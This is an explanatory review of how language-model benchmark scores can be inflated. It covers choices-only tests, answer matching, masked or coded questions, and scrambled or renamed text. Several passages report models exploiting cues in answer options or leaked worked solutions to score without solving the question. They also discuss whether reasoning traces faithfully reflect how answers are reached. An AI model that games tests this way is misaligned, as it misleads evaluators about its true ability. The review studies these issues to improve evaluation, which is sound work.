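Picking out trees from the options alone requires knowing which resources are renewable, which the item was meant to test. It also requires a guess about how people write exams, which the item was not meant to test. That guess relies on a surface cue, but it only helps a model that knows the science. Picking the right option this way is therefore more than a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model can answer the question.

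The argument from success fails here because the four options make one answer much more likely than the rest, though they don't settle it. Other sets of options contain almost no useful information. For example, nobody could tell from 5, 8, 11 and 14 dollars that the question was about Maya's pencils.

Sound reasoning from the options can also lead to a wrong answer. One ARC item in the 2024 study had the options aluminium, copper, plastic and water. Llama 2 guessed that the question was which best conducts electricity and chose copper, which would have been correct. The real question was which was least likely to let electricity flow, so the answer was plastic.

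### Models that reason before answering

In the study with the oil and coal example, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, Balepur and colleagues repeated the choices-only test with twelve stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Each model answered with and without the question, in each case both directly and after writing out its reasoning. This time the prompts contained no solved examples.

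All twelve models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included (the paper gives the number as both 25 and 27), but it helped in only 15 when the question was removed. The table shows choices-only accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
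|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better when they could see the question. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with or without the question when they answered directly, so cues in the options could account for much of their ordinary score. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores for all three models.

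Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. The researchers told the models to use "any strategy necessary". When they switched to a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy with reasoning on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. They attribute such falls mainly to models declining to answer. A choices-only score may therefore be low even when the answer choices contain usable clues.

To find out how the models chose, the researchers read 180 reasoning traces, the texts that models write before answering, from three models on ARC. They found five strategies:

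- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that were false in themselves, such as one in which rabbits eat mice
- naming properties that some options shared
- guessing the missing question
- using shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number

Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the original in meaning in 83% of cases where it then chose the correct answer, and in 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one. A similar analysis of MMLU gave 77% and 13%, but shallow cues were not significantly more common in the MMLU traces that led to wrong answers.

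These figures suggest that models often succeed by recovering the question, but they don't show how the models do so. ARC dates from 2018 and MMLU from 2021, so a model may have seen the items in training and paraphrased them from memory. None of the guesses repeated the original question word for word, but Balepur and colleagues say they cannot rule out leakage.

### The reasoning trace as evidence

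A trace is only useful here if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. Models usually kept the same answer after they began to write out their reasoning. GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered the options of 42 items, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. In one case, the options were proton, neutron and electron, with electron listed twice. The model mentioned the repetition, suggested that it might point to the intended answer, and chose electron.

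Balepur and colleagues call the traces "soft evidence", which seems about right. A justification that the model made up after settling on an answer would also pass the first two checks. The third is harder to pass, but a duplicated option is hard to overlook, whereas a model that responds to a slight difference in length or style might never mention it. Because reasoning has only a small effect on choices-only accuracy, it is also possible that a model often settles on an option before writing anything. The trace would then describe a way of reaching the answer that the model did not need.

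Traces can still suggest experiments. One item asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine. The explanation in its trace was that the others belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong. That result is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the trace alone, though only for one item.

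*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a study of reading comprehension, relies on weaker evidence. It removes both the question and the passage it refers to, leaving only the answer options. Commercial LLMs still beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks without being given solved examples. The study then had models eliminate options one by one, or invent a passage that would justify an option. Accuracy under both strategies closely tracked choices-only accuracy, which the study presents as a sign of genuine reasoning. But similar averages can come from success on different items, as the kappa of 0.32 in the 2024 experiment showed.

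### How much the options give away

Prompting measures how a model uses the options without training it on their patterns. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can learn from those patterns in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column of the table corrects each score for chance.

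| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Attempts to repair a benchmark have sometimes made little difference. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen partly to make the right answer harder to find without the question. Prompted models did score lower on it, but the trained model scored higher than on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, originally had four options, and picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The second version has only two options, but the trained model still scored 83%.

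Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models make questions easier to answer from the options alone. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4-Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. If a classifier could spot all six added options and then do as well on the remaining four as it did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% it actually scored on MMLU-Pro. This fits their suspicion, but MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in other ways.

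The same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when it had not been trained on labelled examples from the benchmark. The 41% it scored after training measures how far the benchmark's answers can be predicted from the options, and the 23% is a better guide to how an ordinary model would do without the questions.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In *answer matching*, the model sees only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second model then judges whether that answer means the same as the reference answer, which it can do without solving the problem.

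They first tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free-form answers exactly. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's pi, another coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice marking of the same problems scored only 0.26, and 85% of its errors credited a model that could not produce the answer unaided. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when judging answers without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

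People graded the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, because no program can check them. When recent models judged whether answers matched the reference, they agreed with people about as consistently as two people agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model scored 60%. Some models' rankings also changed. The total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses without options to go through.

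The low agreement for multiple choice, 0.26, was measured against whether a model could produce the answer, which is a different task from recognising a correct one. It shows that multiple choice is a poor measure of producing answers, which is what Chandak and colleagues care about, but multiple choice may still measure recognition well. The 20-point fall on GPQA-Diamond also doesn't count as 20 points of cheating, since a person who cannot recall a capital city may honestly recognise it in a list.

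Hiding the options is also a masking test, but it is fair only if the question can be answered without them. "Which of these is a renewable resource?" has no definite answer without the list. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and increased the share from science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept vague or multiple answers, and the method doesn't suit tasks such as translation, which have many correct answers.

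Rankings do not always change with the format. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tests six chatbots on 150 questions about one day's news, with and without answer options. The main differences between the chatbots appeared in both formats, but accuracy was higher with options. The study attributes this to chatbots being able to rule out wrong options and to recognising an answer being easier than recalling it. It treats the multiple-choice scores as upper limits.

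### Behaviour on the full question

As with the hypothesis-only tests, a high choices-only score shows that the options contain cues, but not whether a model relies on them when it can read the question. Subtracting the choices-only score from the full score doesn't show this either, because a model that can guess "trees" from the options may still read the question and answer it properly.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether LLMs ignore the question. They searched six sets of commonsense questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question was a wrong option for the other. They gave both questions the two right answers as their only options, for example "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignored the question would choose the same option both times and score 50%. Across 820 such questions, twelve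 LLMs ranked in almost the same order as on the original benchmarks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt.

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that cues in the options were not the main reason for these models' ranking. The result supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about their scores. If all twelve models relied on such cues to a similar degree, every score would be too high and the ranking would stay the same.

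*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2025) tests 27 newer models on 15 benchmarks under two conditions. The models either see the question and options together or reason about the question before seeing the options. If accuracy is higher in the first condition, by more than the options alone can explain, the model must be combining the question and options, perhaps by working backwards from the options. The study finds that this is widespread, most of all in Qwen models, and that more difficult wrong options did not reliably prevent it. The word "exploit" is a little harsh, since checking each option against the question is ordinary exam technique and requires reading the question. But the score does overstate how well the model would do without a list to choose from.

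Deleting every item that models can answer from the options alone would also be a mistake. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, has three LLMs answer items without the question and takes into account how they succeed. When given the full question, models did much better on items they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on items the toolkit flagged as having real shortcuts than on the rest. Many of the items that models can answer from the options are therefore probably easy questions on familiar subjects, and removing them all would make the benchmark harder but not necessarily fairer.

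## Questions with words replaced by codes

The tests described so far removed a whole component of each item, such as the premise or the question. In *Unmasking the Limits of Large Language Models* (2024, revised September 2025), Matsuzaki and Sato instead replaced individual words with codes and recorded how accuracy changed as they replaced more of them. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini two tests, a multiple-choice test called MskQA and a test on an accounting calculation called MskCal. They also gave MskQA to Llama 3.2. All three models are now old.

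### How the codes work

A program picks content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) at random from a text until it reaches the chosen masking rate. A second language model, Gemma 2, then gives each chosen word a code and makes a table listing the word's part of speech, a category such as "organisation" and a short description of its meaning. The model under test receives the coded text and the table.

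One news question was about which pop duo were in a legal battle, and the answer was Hall & Oates. In the coded version of the passage, "suing" became r033, which the table described as a verb meaning "to initiate legal action". "Restraining", in "restraining order", became r030, defined as "legal order prohibiting action".

The researchers compared four variants:

- Regular masking uses the table as Gemma 2 wrote it. A few codes have no gloss because Gemma 2 failed to produce one.
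- Partial lifting puts the original word back wherever the gloss is missing.
- Strict masking removes every gloss but keeps the part of speech and category.
- Lenient masking leaves verbs in plain text, along with other words that share a verb's dictionary form.

Glosses were missing for an average of 4.2% of the codes in the news questions and 2% or less in the other two sets, so regular masking and partial lifting are almost the same.

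The news questions came from RealtimeQA, a benchmark that publishes questions about each week's news. Matsuzaki and Sato used 100 questions from November 2023 to January 2024, each with a passage containing the answer. They chose these dates because, by their account, GPT-4's training data ended in September 2023. This is a sensible guard against memorisation, but they give no cut-off for the newer models they tested. They also used GPT-4o-mini to discard passages that didn't give enough information to answer the question, which may have left a set that suits that model.

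For comparison, a Llama 3 model wrote 100 simple questions about six well-known documents, including the US Declaration of Independence and the United Nations Charter. The models probably knew these texts already. The third set came from AQuA-RAT, a 2017 collection of mathematics word problems with five options each. In the main version of this test, the model also received a worked solution whose words were replaced by codes in the same way. The numbers and answer options stayed in plain text.

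### Accuracy at different masking rates

The researchers raised the masking rate in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten runs at each step. The table gives their approximate results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Question set | Chance level | Accuracy with over 80% of content words masked | Highest masking rate at which accuracy stayed around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Well-known documents | 25% | 70% | 70% |
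| Mathematics, with worked solution | 20% | 70% | 50% |

GPT-4o did better, staying at about 80% on the mathematics problems until the masking rate reached 70%. Llama 3.2 did worse than GPT-4o-mini. With only 100 news questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about ten points, despite the ten runs.

The three curves also had different shapes. Accuracy on the documents fell slowly at first and faster later, while accuracy on the mathematics problems fell in a nearly straight line. Accuracy on the news questions fell early and then levelled off, forming an S-shaped curve.

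These shapes don't necessarily reveal anything about how the models reason. A perfect solver would answer whenever the remaining words were sufficient and otherwise guess. If the codes have no glosses, each word has a probability r of being replaced, and every question depends on a single word, the share of questions still solvable is 1 − r, a straight line. If either of two words is enough, the share is 1 − r², which falls slowly at first. If both words are needed, it is (1 − r)², which falls quickly and then levels off. At a masking rate of 50%, the three shares are 50%, 75% and 25%. Questions that need several of a larger set of words can produce an S-shape. The curves could therefore differ only because some texts repeat their important information more than others.

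Lenient masking kept accuracy higher, especially on the documents. This might mean that verbs are particularly useful, but lenient masking also hides fewer words at the same nominal rate. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to leave an equal number of nouns in plain text.

### Measures of background knowledge

Matsuzaki and Sato report the retention ratio, which they call *normalised accuracy*, without correcting it for chance. They also define *knowledge independence*, which is meant to show how little a model's answers depend on background knowledge:

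knowledge independence = 1 − (accuracy on the question set / accuracy on the documents)

Both accuracies come from the same masking rate. At rates above 80%, the approximate scores in the table give 1 − 50/70 = 0.29 for the news questions and 1 − 70/70 = 0 for the mathematics problems. By this measure, the mathematics problems depend more on background knowledge than the news questions do, although the researchers expected the reverse.

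They suggest that the value is low at high masking rates because missing words make calculation harder. But harder calculation would lower accuracy on the mathematics problems, and so raise their knowledge independence. The value fell because accuracy dropped less on those problems than on the documents. The measure also gives high values to models that fail. A model that guessed at random on the news questions would score 1 − 25/70 = 0.64, more than twice GPT-4o-mini's value.

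The documents are a poor reference point, since a model may do well on them either because it knows the texts or because the questions are easy. Llama 3 was instructed to write questions that a middle-school student could answer from the text alone.

### What the masks left visible

At a masking rate of 100%, the program replaces every word on its list and leaves the other words unchanged. In the paper's appendix, masking the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence at this rate replaces 27 of its 71 words (38%) with codes. All the function words remain, and so does the phrase "the Laws of Nature and of Nature's", followed by a code with the gloss "higher power". Anyone who knows the Declaration could recognise it and fill in the missing words from memory.

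The appendix's question about this sentence asks for the main purpose of the Declaration. A solver can also answer it without recognising the sentence. Each word keeps the same code throughout the prompt, so the solver can look for codes that occur in both the options and the passage.

| Original option | Coded option | Codes also in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| To establish a new government | To r017 a r026 r020 | None |
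| To elect a new president | To r014 a r026 r032 | None |
| To explain why a separation is necessary | To r019 why a r037 is r025 | r037, r025 |
| To declare war on another country | To r011 r042 on another r008 | r011 |

The third option is correct and shares the most codes with the passage. Matching codes requires no glosses, so it also works under strict masking. It could be a crude surface cue, since a program that only counts matches would get the answer right. A careful reader could use the same codes more intelligently, by noticing that something in the passage "r005 r025" and that the sentence ends with the r037. The score doesn't show which of these a model did. Because the codes are consistent, strict masking partly tests whether a model can read familiar sentences with unfamiliar names in them.

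The answer to the Hall & Oates question can also be inferred from the parts of speech listed in the table. At a masking rate of 50%, the passage still names Daryl Hall and John Oates, and two of the four options, Simon & Garfunkel and The White Stripes, are in plain text, so a reader can rule them out. The table describes both remaining options as a "music duo", but lists one as a proper noun and the other as a determiner, the class of words that includes "the". The option listed as a determiner therefore probably begins with "The", so the other is more likely to be Hall & Oates. Strict masking would not remove this clue, because it keeps the parts of speech.

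A model's score under regular masking also depends partly on the quality of Gemma 2's glosses, which varies. "Higher power" nearly gives away the word "God", but the entry for "one" in "after one obtained" is "individual number", although the word refers to a person. The researchers did notice one leak, web addresses in some news passages, and removed them. Accuracy was higher before the removal.

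Models can infer much of a passage's meaning from function words and word endings, even without a table. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced every content word in a passage about US law with "BLANK", keeping endings such as "-ed" and "-s". Gemini 3 Pro recovered the main point, that federal law overrides conflicting state law, and correctly named Massachusetts as the state in the example. However, it said the example was about cigarette packages, when the original was about hearing aids. The passage came from a published paper, so the model may have seen it before, but the researchers say that no model in their experiments recovered the detail about hearing aids.

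They also tried a sports report on the day it was published, with most of its content words replaced by nonsense. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that it was about American football and that a team was offering a player a one-year deal for 12 million dollars. The numbers were still visible, and "88" and "884" probably helped it recognise receptions and yards. But it named the wrong teams and interpreted "underpaid" as "put on waivers". The model might therefore correctly answer a question about the report's subject but not one about which team wanted the player. These are only a few selected examples, but they show that the general meaning can be recoverable even when most content words are masked.

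Masking does not reliably prevent recall either. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models could often reproduce economic figures from before their training cut-off, and masking did not stop them.

### The answer inside the worked solution

The mathematics test has a more serious leak. Its main version was supposed to give the model a worked solution without the answer. In the appendix's example, four dogs weigh 25, 31, 43 and 41 pounds, and a fifth weighs y pounds. The model must find y, given that the average weight of all five dogs equals that of the first four. The options are 31, 33, 35, 37 and 39.

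The worked solution adds the four weights to get 140, divides by 4 to get 35, and ends with an equation showing that y is 35. At a masking rate of 100%, the words, the equals signs and the letter y become codes, but the numbers remain. The correct answer, 35, appears six times in the solution. The only other answer option in it is 31, which appears once, as the weight of a dog. A model could choose the right option by copying the last number in the solution.

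The example also contains a technical error. The program should have replaced only whole words, but it replaced every letter y, including the one at the end of "respectively", which left most of that word visible.

When the researchers left out the worked solution, accuracy fell to about half, so much of the 70% accuracy at high masking rates came from the solution. When they gave the question and the solution different numbers, accuracy never rose above 40%. This would fit with the models copying numbers, but the researchers found inconsistencies in how the numbers had been changed, so the result is hard to interpret.

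Even without the solution, both GPT models stayed above the 20% chance level when every maskable word was a code. Matsuzaki and Sato suggest that some form of systematic reasoning persists. That may be so, but the models could also have used the visible numbers in other ways. In the dog problem, a solver who saw four weights and no instructions might average them and get 35. That is also the middle option, so someone who knew nothing about the problem might choose it. AQuA-RAT had also been public for years, so a model might have seen the item in training and recognised it from its numbers.

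### Masked instructions in MskCal

MskCal questions require numerical answers instead of a choice among options. The prompt gives sales figures for a product and sets out steps for estimating the effect of a recall. One step is P = E / (B + C), where P is the price per unit. E is sales of 1,980 million yen, and B + C is the sum of two unit figures, 27,720 and 3,960, so P is 62,500 yen. The model has to match each figure to its letter, and the dates in the prompt help.

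The researchers ran ten trials at each masking rate and checked five quantities in each trial. In one condition, codes could replace words anywhere in the prompt. In the other, the section explaining the calculation stayed in plain text. The first number in each cell below is the share of quantities the model answered, and the second is the success rate among those answers.

| Masking rate | GPT-4o-mini, codes anywhere | GPT-4o-mini, calculation section in plain text | GPT-4o, calculation section in plain text |
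|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100%; 94% | 100%; 96% | 100%; 100% |
| 40% | 38%; 68% | 100%; 82% | 100%; 96% |
| 60% | 24%; 95% | 80%; 57.5% | 92%; 100% |
| 80% | 26%; 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates are misleading without the response rates. At 60%, when codes could appear anywhere, GPT-4o-mini gave an answer for only 24% of the quantities, and 95% of those answers were correct. The model may have answered only in the easier trials. Overall, it got about 23% of the quantities right, compared with 46% when the calculation section was in plain text, where its success rate was 57.5%. Some of GPT-4o-mini's errors came from missing zeros, which produced relative errors of around 1,000%, or roughly a factor of ten, while GPT-4o made no such errors.

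With the calculation section in plain text, GPT-4o went from almost perfect results at 60% masking to no answers at 80%. Matsuzaki and Sato explain that by then the masking had hidden the task instructions. This drop is not evidence about the model's arithmetic, because a model that cannot tell what to do cannot show whether it can calculate. It may even have been sensible not to answer.

Masked instructions may not be the whole explanation, however. When codes could appear anywhere, including in the instructions, GPT-4o-mini still answered 26% of the time at the 80% masking rate. Perhaps the selection of words to mask sometimes left a useful part of the instructions readable. The test uses a single accounting prompt, so the results could depend heavily on which words were hidden. Keeping the instructions in plain text at every masking rate would have avoided the problem.

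### Reading a drop as reliance on surface patterns

According to the abstract of the 2024 version, performance dropped significantly when codes had no semantic clues, "indicating LLMs' reliance on surface-level patterns". The revised abstract omits this claim, which is an improvement because the drop in performance does not support it.

A model's failure on coded questions is evidence that it isn't reasoning only if the questions can still be solved. Removing a word's meaning often removes information needed for the answer. If unexplained codes replaced the names of Hall and Oates in both the passage and the options, even a perfect reasoner might be unable to tell which duo the passage was about, and its accuracy would fall too.

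If anything, the drop suggests the opposite of the claim in the 2024 abstract. Strict masking keeps the word order, the function words, the parts of speech and the matches between codes. A model that relied only on these surface features should do about as well without the glosses, so a model that does worse was probably using the meanings. The researchers may have meant that the models depend more on the meanings of individual words than on the logical structure of a text. That could be true, but human readers also need to know what the words mean.

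The results also differ between question sets. On the mathematics problems with worked solutions, both GPT models did better under strict masking, which removes the glosses, than under regular masking. Many of the answers could be worked out from the numbers alone, and vague descriptions of ordinary words may have distracted the models. On the documents, strict masking lowered accuracy at medium masking rates, but at rates of 85% or more accuracy was about the same as with partial lifting.

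If the news questions really do postdate the models' training data, the models could not have memorised them, so the drop is unlikely to come from the codes blocking recall. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used the same reasoning to study a common practice in finance. Researchers often replace company names and other details with placeholders before asking an LLM to make a prediction from an old document, so that the model cannot recall what happened next. Worse predictions after this change do not by themselves show that the model had been relying on memory.

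Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company conference calls held after its training cut-off and estimate how likely each company was to have its credit rating lowered. The estimates predicted actual downgrades better when the model read the original transcripts than versions with placeholders. Since the model could not have memorised the outcomes, the placeholders probably removed useful information. For instance, laying off 10,000 employees may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a sign of careful management at a profitable technology company, and the two announcements look identical when the name and number are hidden.

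They also found that placeholders change how a model interprets the remaining text. They asked the model to assess ten credit-risk factors and quote its evidence for each. By their estimate, about 59% of the lost predictive value came from cases where the model quoted the same passage but judged the risk differently. The rest came from cases where it lost evidence or chose other passages. In MskQA, too, a code in one sentence might change how a model understands the next.

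Other researchers have interpreted a similar curve favourably. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) replaced random words in radio transcripts with a fixed mask and had LLMs classify the transcripts. Performance generally declined gradually, which the paper describes as tolerance of missing words up to moderate masking rates. That description fits the curve, but the curve does not show whether the models inferred the missing words or classified the transcripts from other clues.

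### The missing human baseline

Matsuzaki and Sato did not test people on the coded questions, so we cannot tell whether 50% on the news questions is a poor score. For a fair comparison, people would need the same text, table and options. If their accuracy fell as far as GPT-4o-mini's, the drop would not indicate a weakness specific to language models.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas write that people seem to be worse than LLMs at interpreting passages full of nonsense words, but they give no human scores. Lupyan and Yang (2026) call the models' ability "clearly superhuman" in a related paper, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*.

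Research on second-language reading offers a rough comparison. In 2000, Hu and Nation replaced some of the words in a story with nonsense words, and no learner understood the story adequately when one word in five was nonsense. In the Declaration passage, a masking rate of only about 50% would replace that share of the words. A replication led by Kremmel, with 104 adult learners in Sri Lanka, did not reproduce all of Hu and Nation's findings. Nor did Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), who tested 94 advanced learners in *Lexical coverage and reading comprehension revisited* on versions with up to 10% of the words unknown. Comprehension tended to improve as readers knew more of the words, but some of the differences were not statistically significant. These studies don't establish how well fluent readers would do on MskQA, particularly with a table of glosses to help them.

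## Questions with scrambled letters, shuffled words or renamed terms

Researchers can also alter a question without removing any information, by scrambling letters, shuffling words or renaming familiar things, as in the version of the pencil question about dorps. They often take a drop in accuracy on such questions as a sign of memorisation, but it can have other causes. The new version may be harder to read, be much longer, or hide a word that helps the model recall useful knowledge. In some cases the change has also altered the right answer.

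### Scrambled letters

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on news sentences in which the letters of each word were scrambled but numerals were left unchanged. One began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The models had to restore the sentence in one task and answer a multiple-choice question about it in another, with the question and options spelled normally.

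The sentences, which served as a control, came from RealtimeQA and concerned news from 17 March to 4 August 2023. GPT-4 could not have memorised them because the version tested dated from 14 March.

Cao and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each scrambled sentence into the original, then counted the edits needed to do the same for the model's attempt at unscrambling it. The recovery rate is the percentage by which the model reduced the number of edits. With every word fully scrambled and three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's recovery rate was 96% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 73%. Llama 2's attempts needed more edits than the scrambled sentences did.

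For the question-answering task, they also replaced the letters with random ones, which left the sentence unreadable. Accuracy on that version shows how much a model can score from the question, the options and its general knowledge. They then calculated:

(accuracy on scrambled text − accuracy on random letters) / (accuracy on original text − accuracy on random letters)

Retention scores can be corrected for guessing with a measured baseline, which is clearly better than assuming a chance level of 25%. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its performance when every word was scrambled.

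On the mathematics problems in AQuA-RAT, scrambling the letters in every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. The numbers were still readable, so some of the remaining accuracy may have come from them. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also much worse than GPT-4 at unscrambling news text, so it may have been unable to read the questions. Its drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had memorised the problems.

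Training on scrambled text makes a model much better at reading it. Cao and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text with some scrambled words. It then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180B, a model almost fourteen times its size. The same training on ordinary Wikipedia text had little effect on most of the tasks.

### Tokens and typing errors

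Scrambled text is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives text as a series of numbers. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed list and passes the model a number for each one. Developers build the list from character sequences that are frequent in ordinary text. A common word such as "pencils" may be a single token, while "pnecils" may become three or four fragments that have little to do with pencils elsewhere in the training data. Swapping two letters can therefore give the model a different and longer series of numbers.

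Ordinary typing errors have the same effect on a smaller scale. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that Qwen's accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, fell from around 40% to around 27% at 70% noise. On XNLI, a multilingual set of sentence pairs, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed at 10% noise, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points at the highest noise level. The study suggests that typing errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than they disrupt classification.

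That may be true, but the two tasks differ in other ways. A mathematics problem usually needs every quantity and relation, so one misread word can make the answer wrong, whereas a sentence pair often contains several clues to its label. Guessing would also get a third of the sentence pairs right but almost none of the mathematics problems, so accuracy on the sentence pairs has a limit on how far it can fall. A fairer test would compare how much accuracy models keep, after correcting for chance, on problems that need the same number of words.

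### Shuffled words

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, shuffled words in COPA, a test that gives a premise and asks which of two options is its more plausible cause or effect. In one item, a host cancelled a party, and the solver has to choose the cause:

| Original option | Shuffled option |
|---|---|
| She worried she would catch the flu. | She would she catch the worried flu. |
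| She was certain she had the flu. (correct) | She had was she the certain flu. |

With the options shuffled in this way, RoBERTa still averaged 78%, where chance is 50%. The model may be ignoring syntax and matching words. Alternatively, the words alone may be enough to answer most of these questions, in which case a reader who understands syntax perfectly would also do well. A person could probably choose the second option from "had" and "certain" without being able to reconstruct the sentence.

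Kavumba and colleagues took the result as a sign of surface cues. They separated the items that most of their models had solved with shuffled options from the rest, then tested RoBERTa on both groups with the options in normal order. After training on 8 to 100 examples, it scored 82% to 88% on the first group and only 54% to 58% on the second. As with the split of SNLI into Easy and Hard items, the first group may simply be easier. The link between flu and a cancelled party is also the sort of everyday knowledge that COPA is meant to test.

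Testing whether a model ignores syntax requires questions in which word order determines the answer. Kavumba and colleagues also ran such a test, using a dataset called HANS. In one example, the premise is "The president advised the doctor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor advised the president". The words are identical, but the hypothesis doesn't follow. RoBERTa, trained on 16 MultiNLI examples per label, scored 98.7% on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis did follow and 7.4% on those where it didn't. Unlike the 78% on COPA, these scores make it hard to dispute that the model neglected sentence structure, at least for this small model with very little training.

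### Renamed terms, new spellings and restated logic

Three newer benchmarks change the form of questions more thoroughly and compare the results with those on the original questions. *MMLU-SR* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) replaces key terms in MMLU with arbitrary words and adds definitions. One original question asks which disease's carriers an enzyme assay can identify, and the answer is Tay-Sachs disease. In the new version, "enzyme assay" becomes "Hat", defined as a laboratory technique for measuring enzyme activity, and the four diseases become "Bard", "Jump", "Zelly" and "Dummy", each with its own definition. The definitions appear next to the new words, so the solver does not have to consult a table, as it does for the codes in MskQA.

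| Model | Original MMLU | Terms renamed in the question | Terms renamed in the options | Terms renamed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.1% | 71.0% | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.5% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 57.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand the concepts poorly, because someone who truly understands a concept should cope with a new name for it.

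In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. These puzzles give school students some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the students have to work out the language's rules. Swapping letters at random could destroy those rules. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, so the letters in each pair have to stay together. If e and i became o and u, *evsiz* ("homeless") would become *ovsuz*, and a solver could still find the pattern. Khouja and colleagues wrote separate respelling rules for each puzzle and produced up to six versions of it. They also removed the names of the languages.

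Khouja and colleagues tested fifteen models and model settings. The best score was about 59% on the original puzzles and 48%, by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. GPT-5's score fell to 29% when they counted only its worst result across the versions of each question. That lower figure exaggerates the effect of spelling, because the worst of several attempts will be below average even if a model's mistakes are random.

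In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) restated logic problems in forms meant to be equivalent. Their benchmark, *LogiQAte*, has 1,108 questions. The table shows results for prompts without solved examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode.

| Task | What changes | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | Plain premises become chains of negations | 98% → 56% | 82% → 69% |
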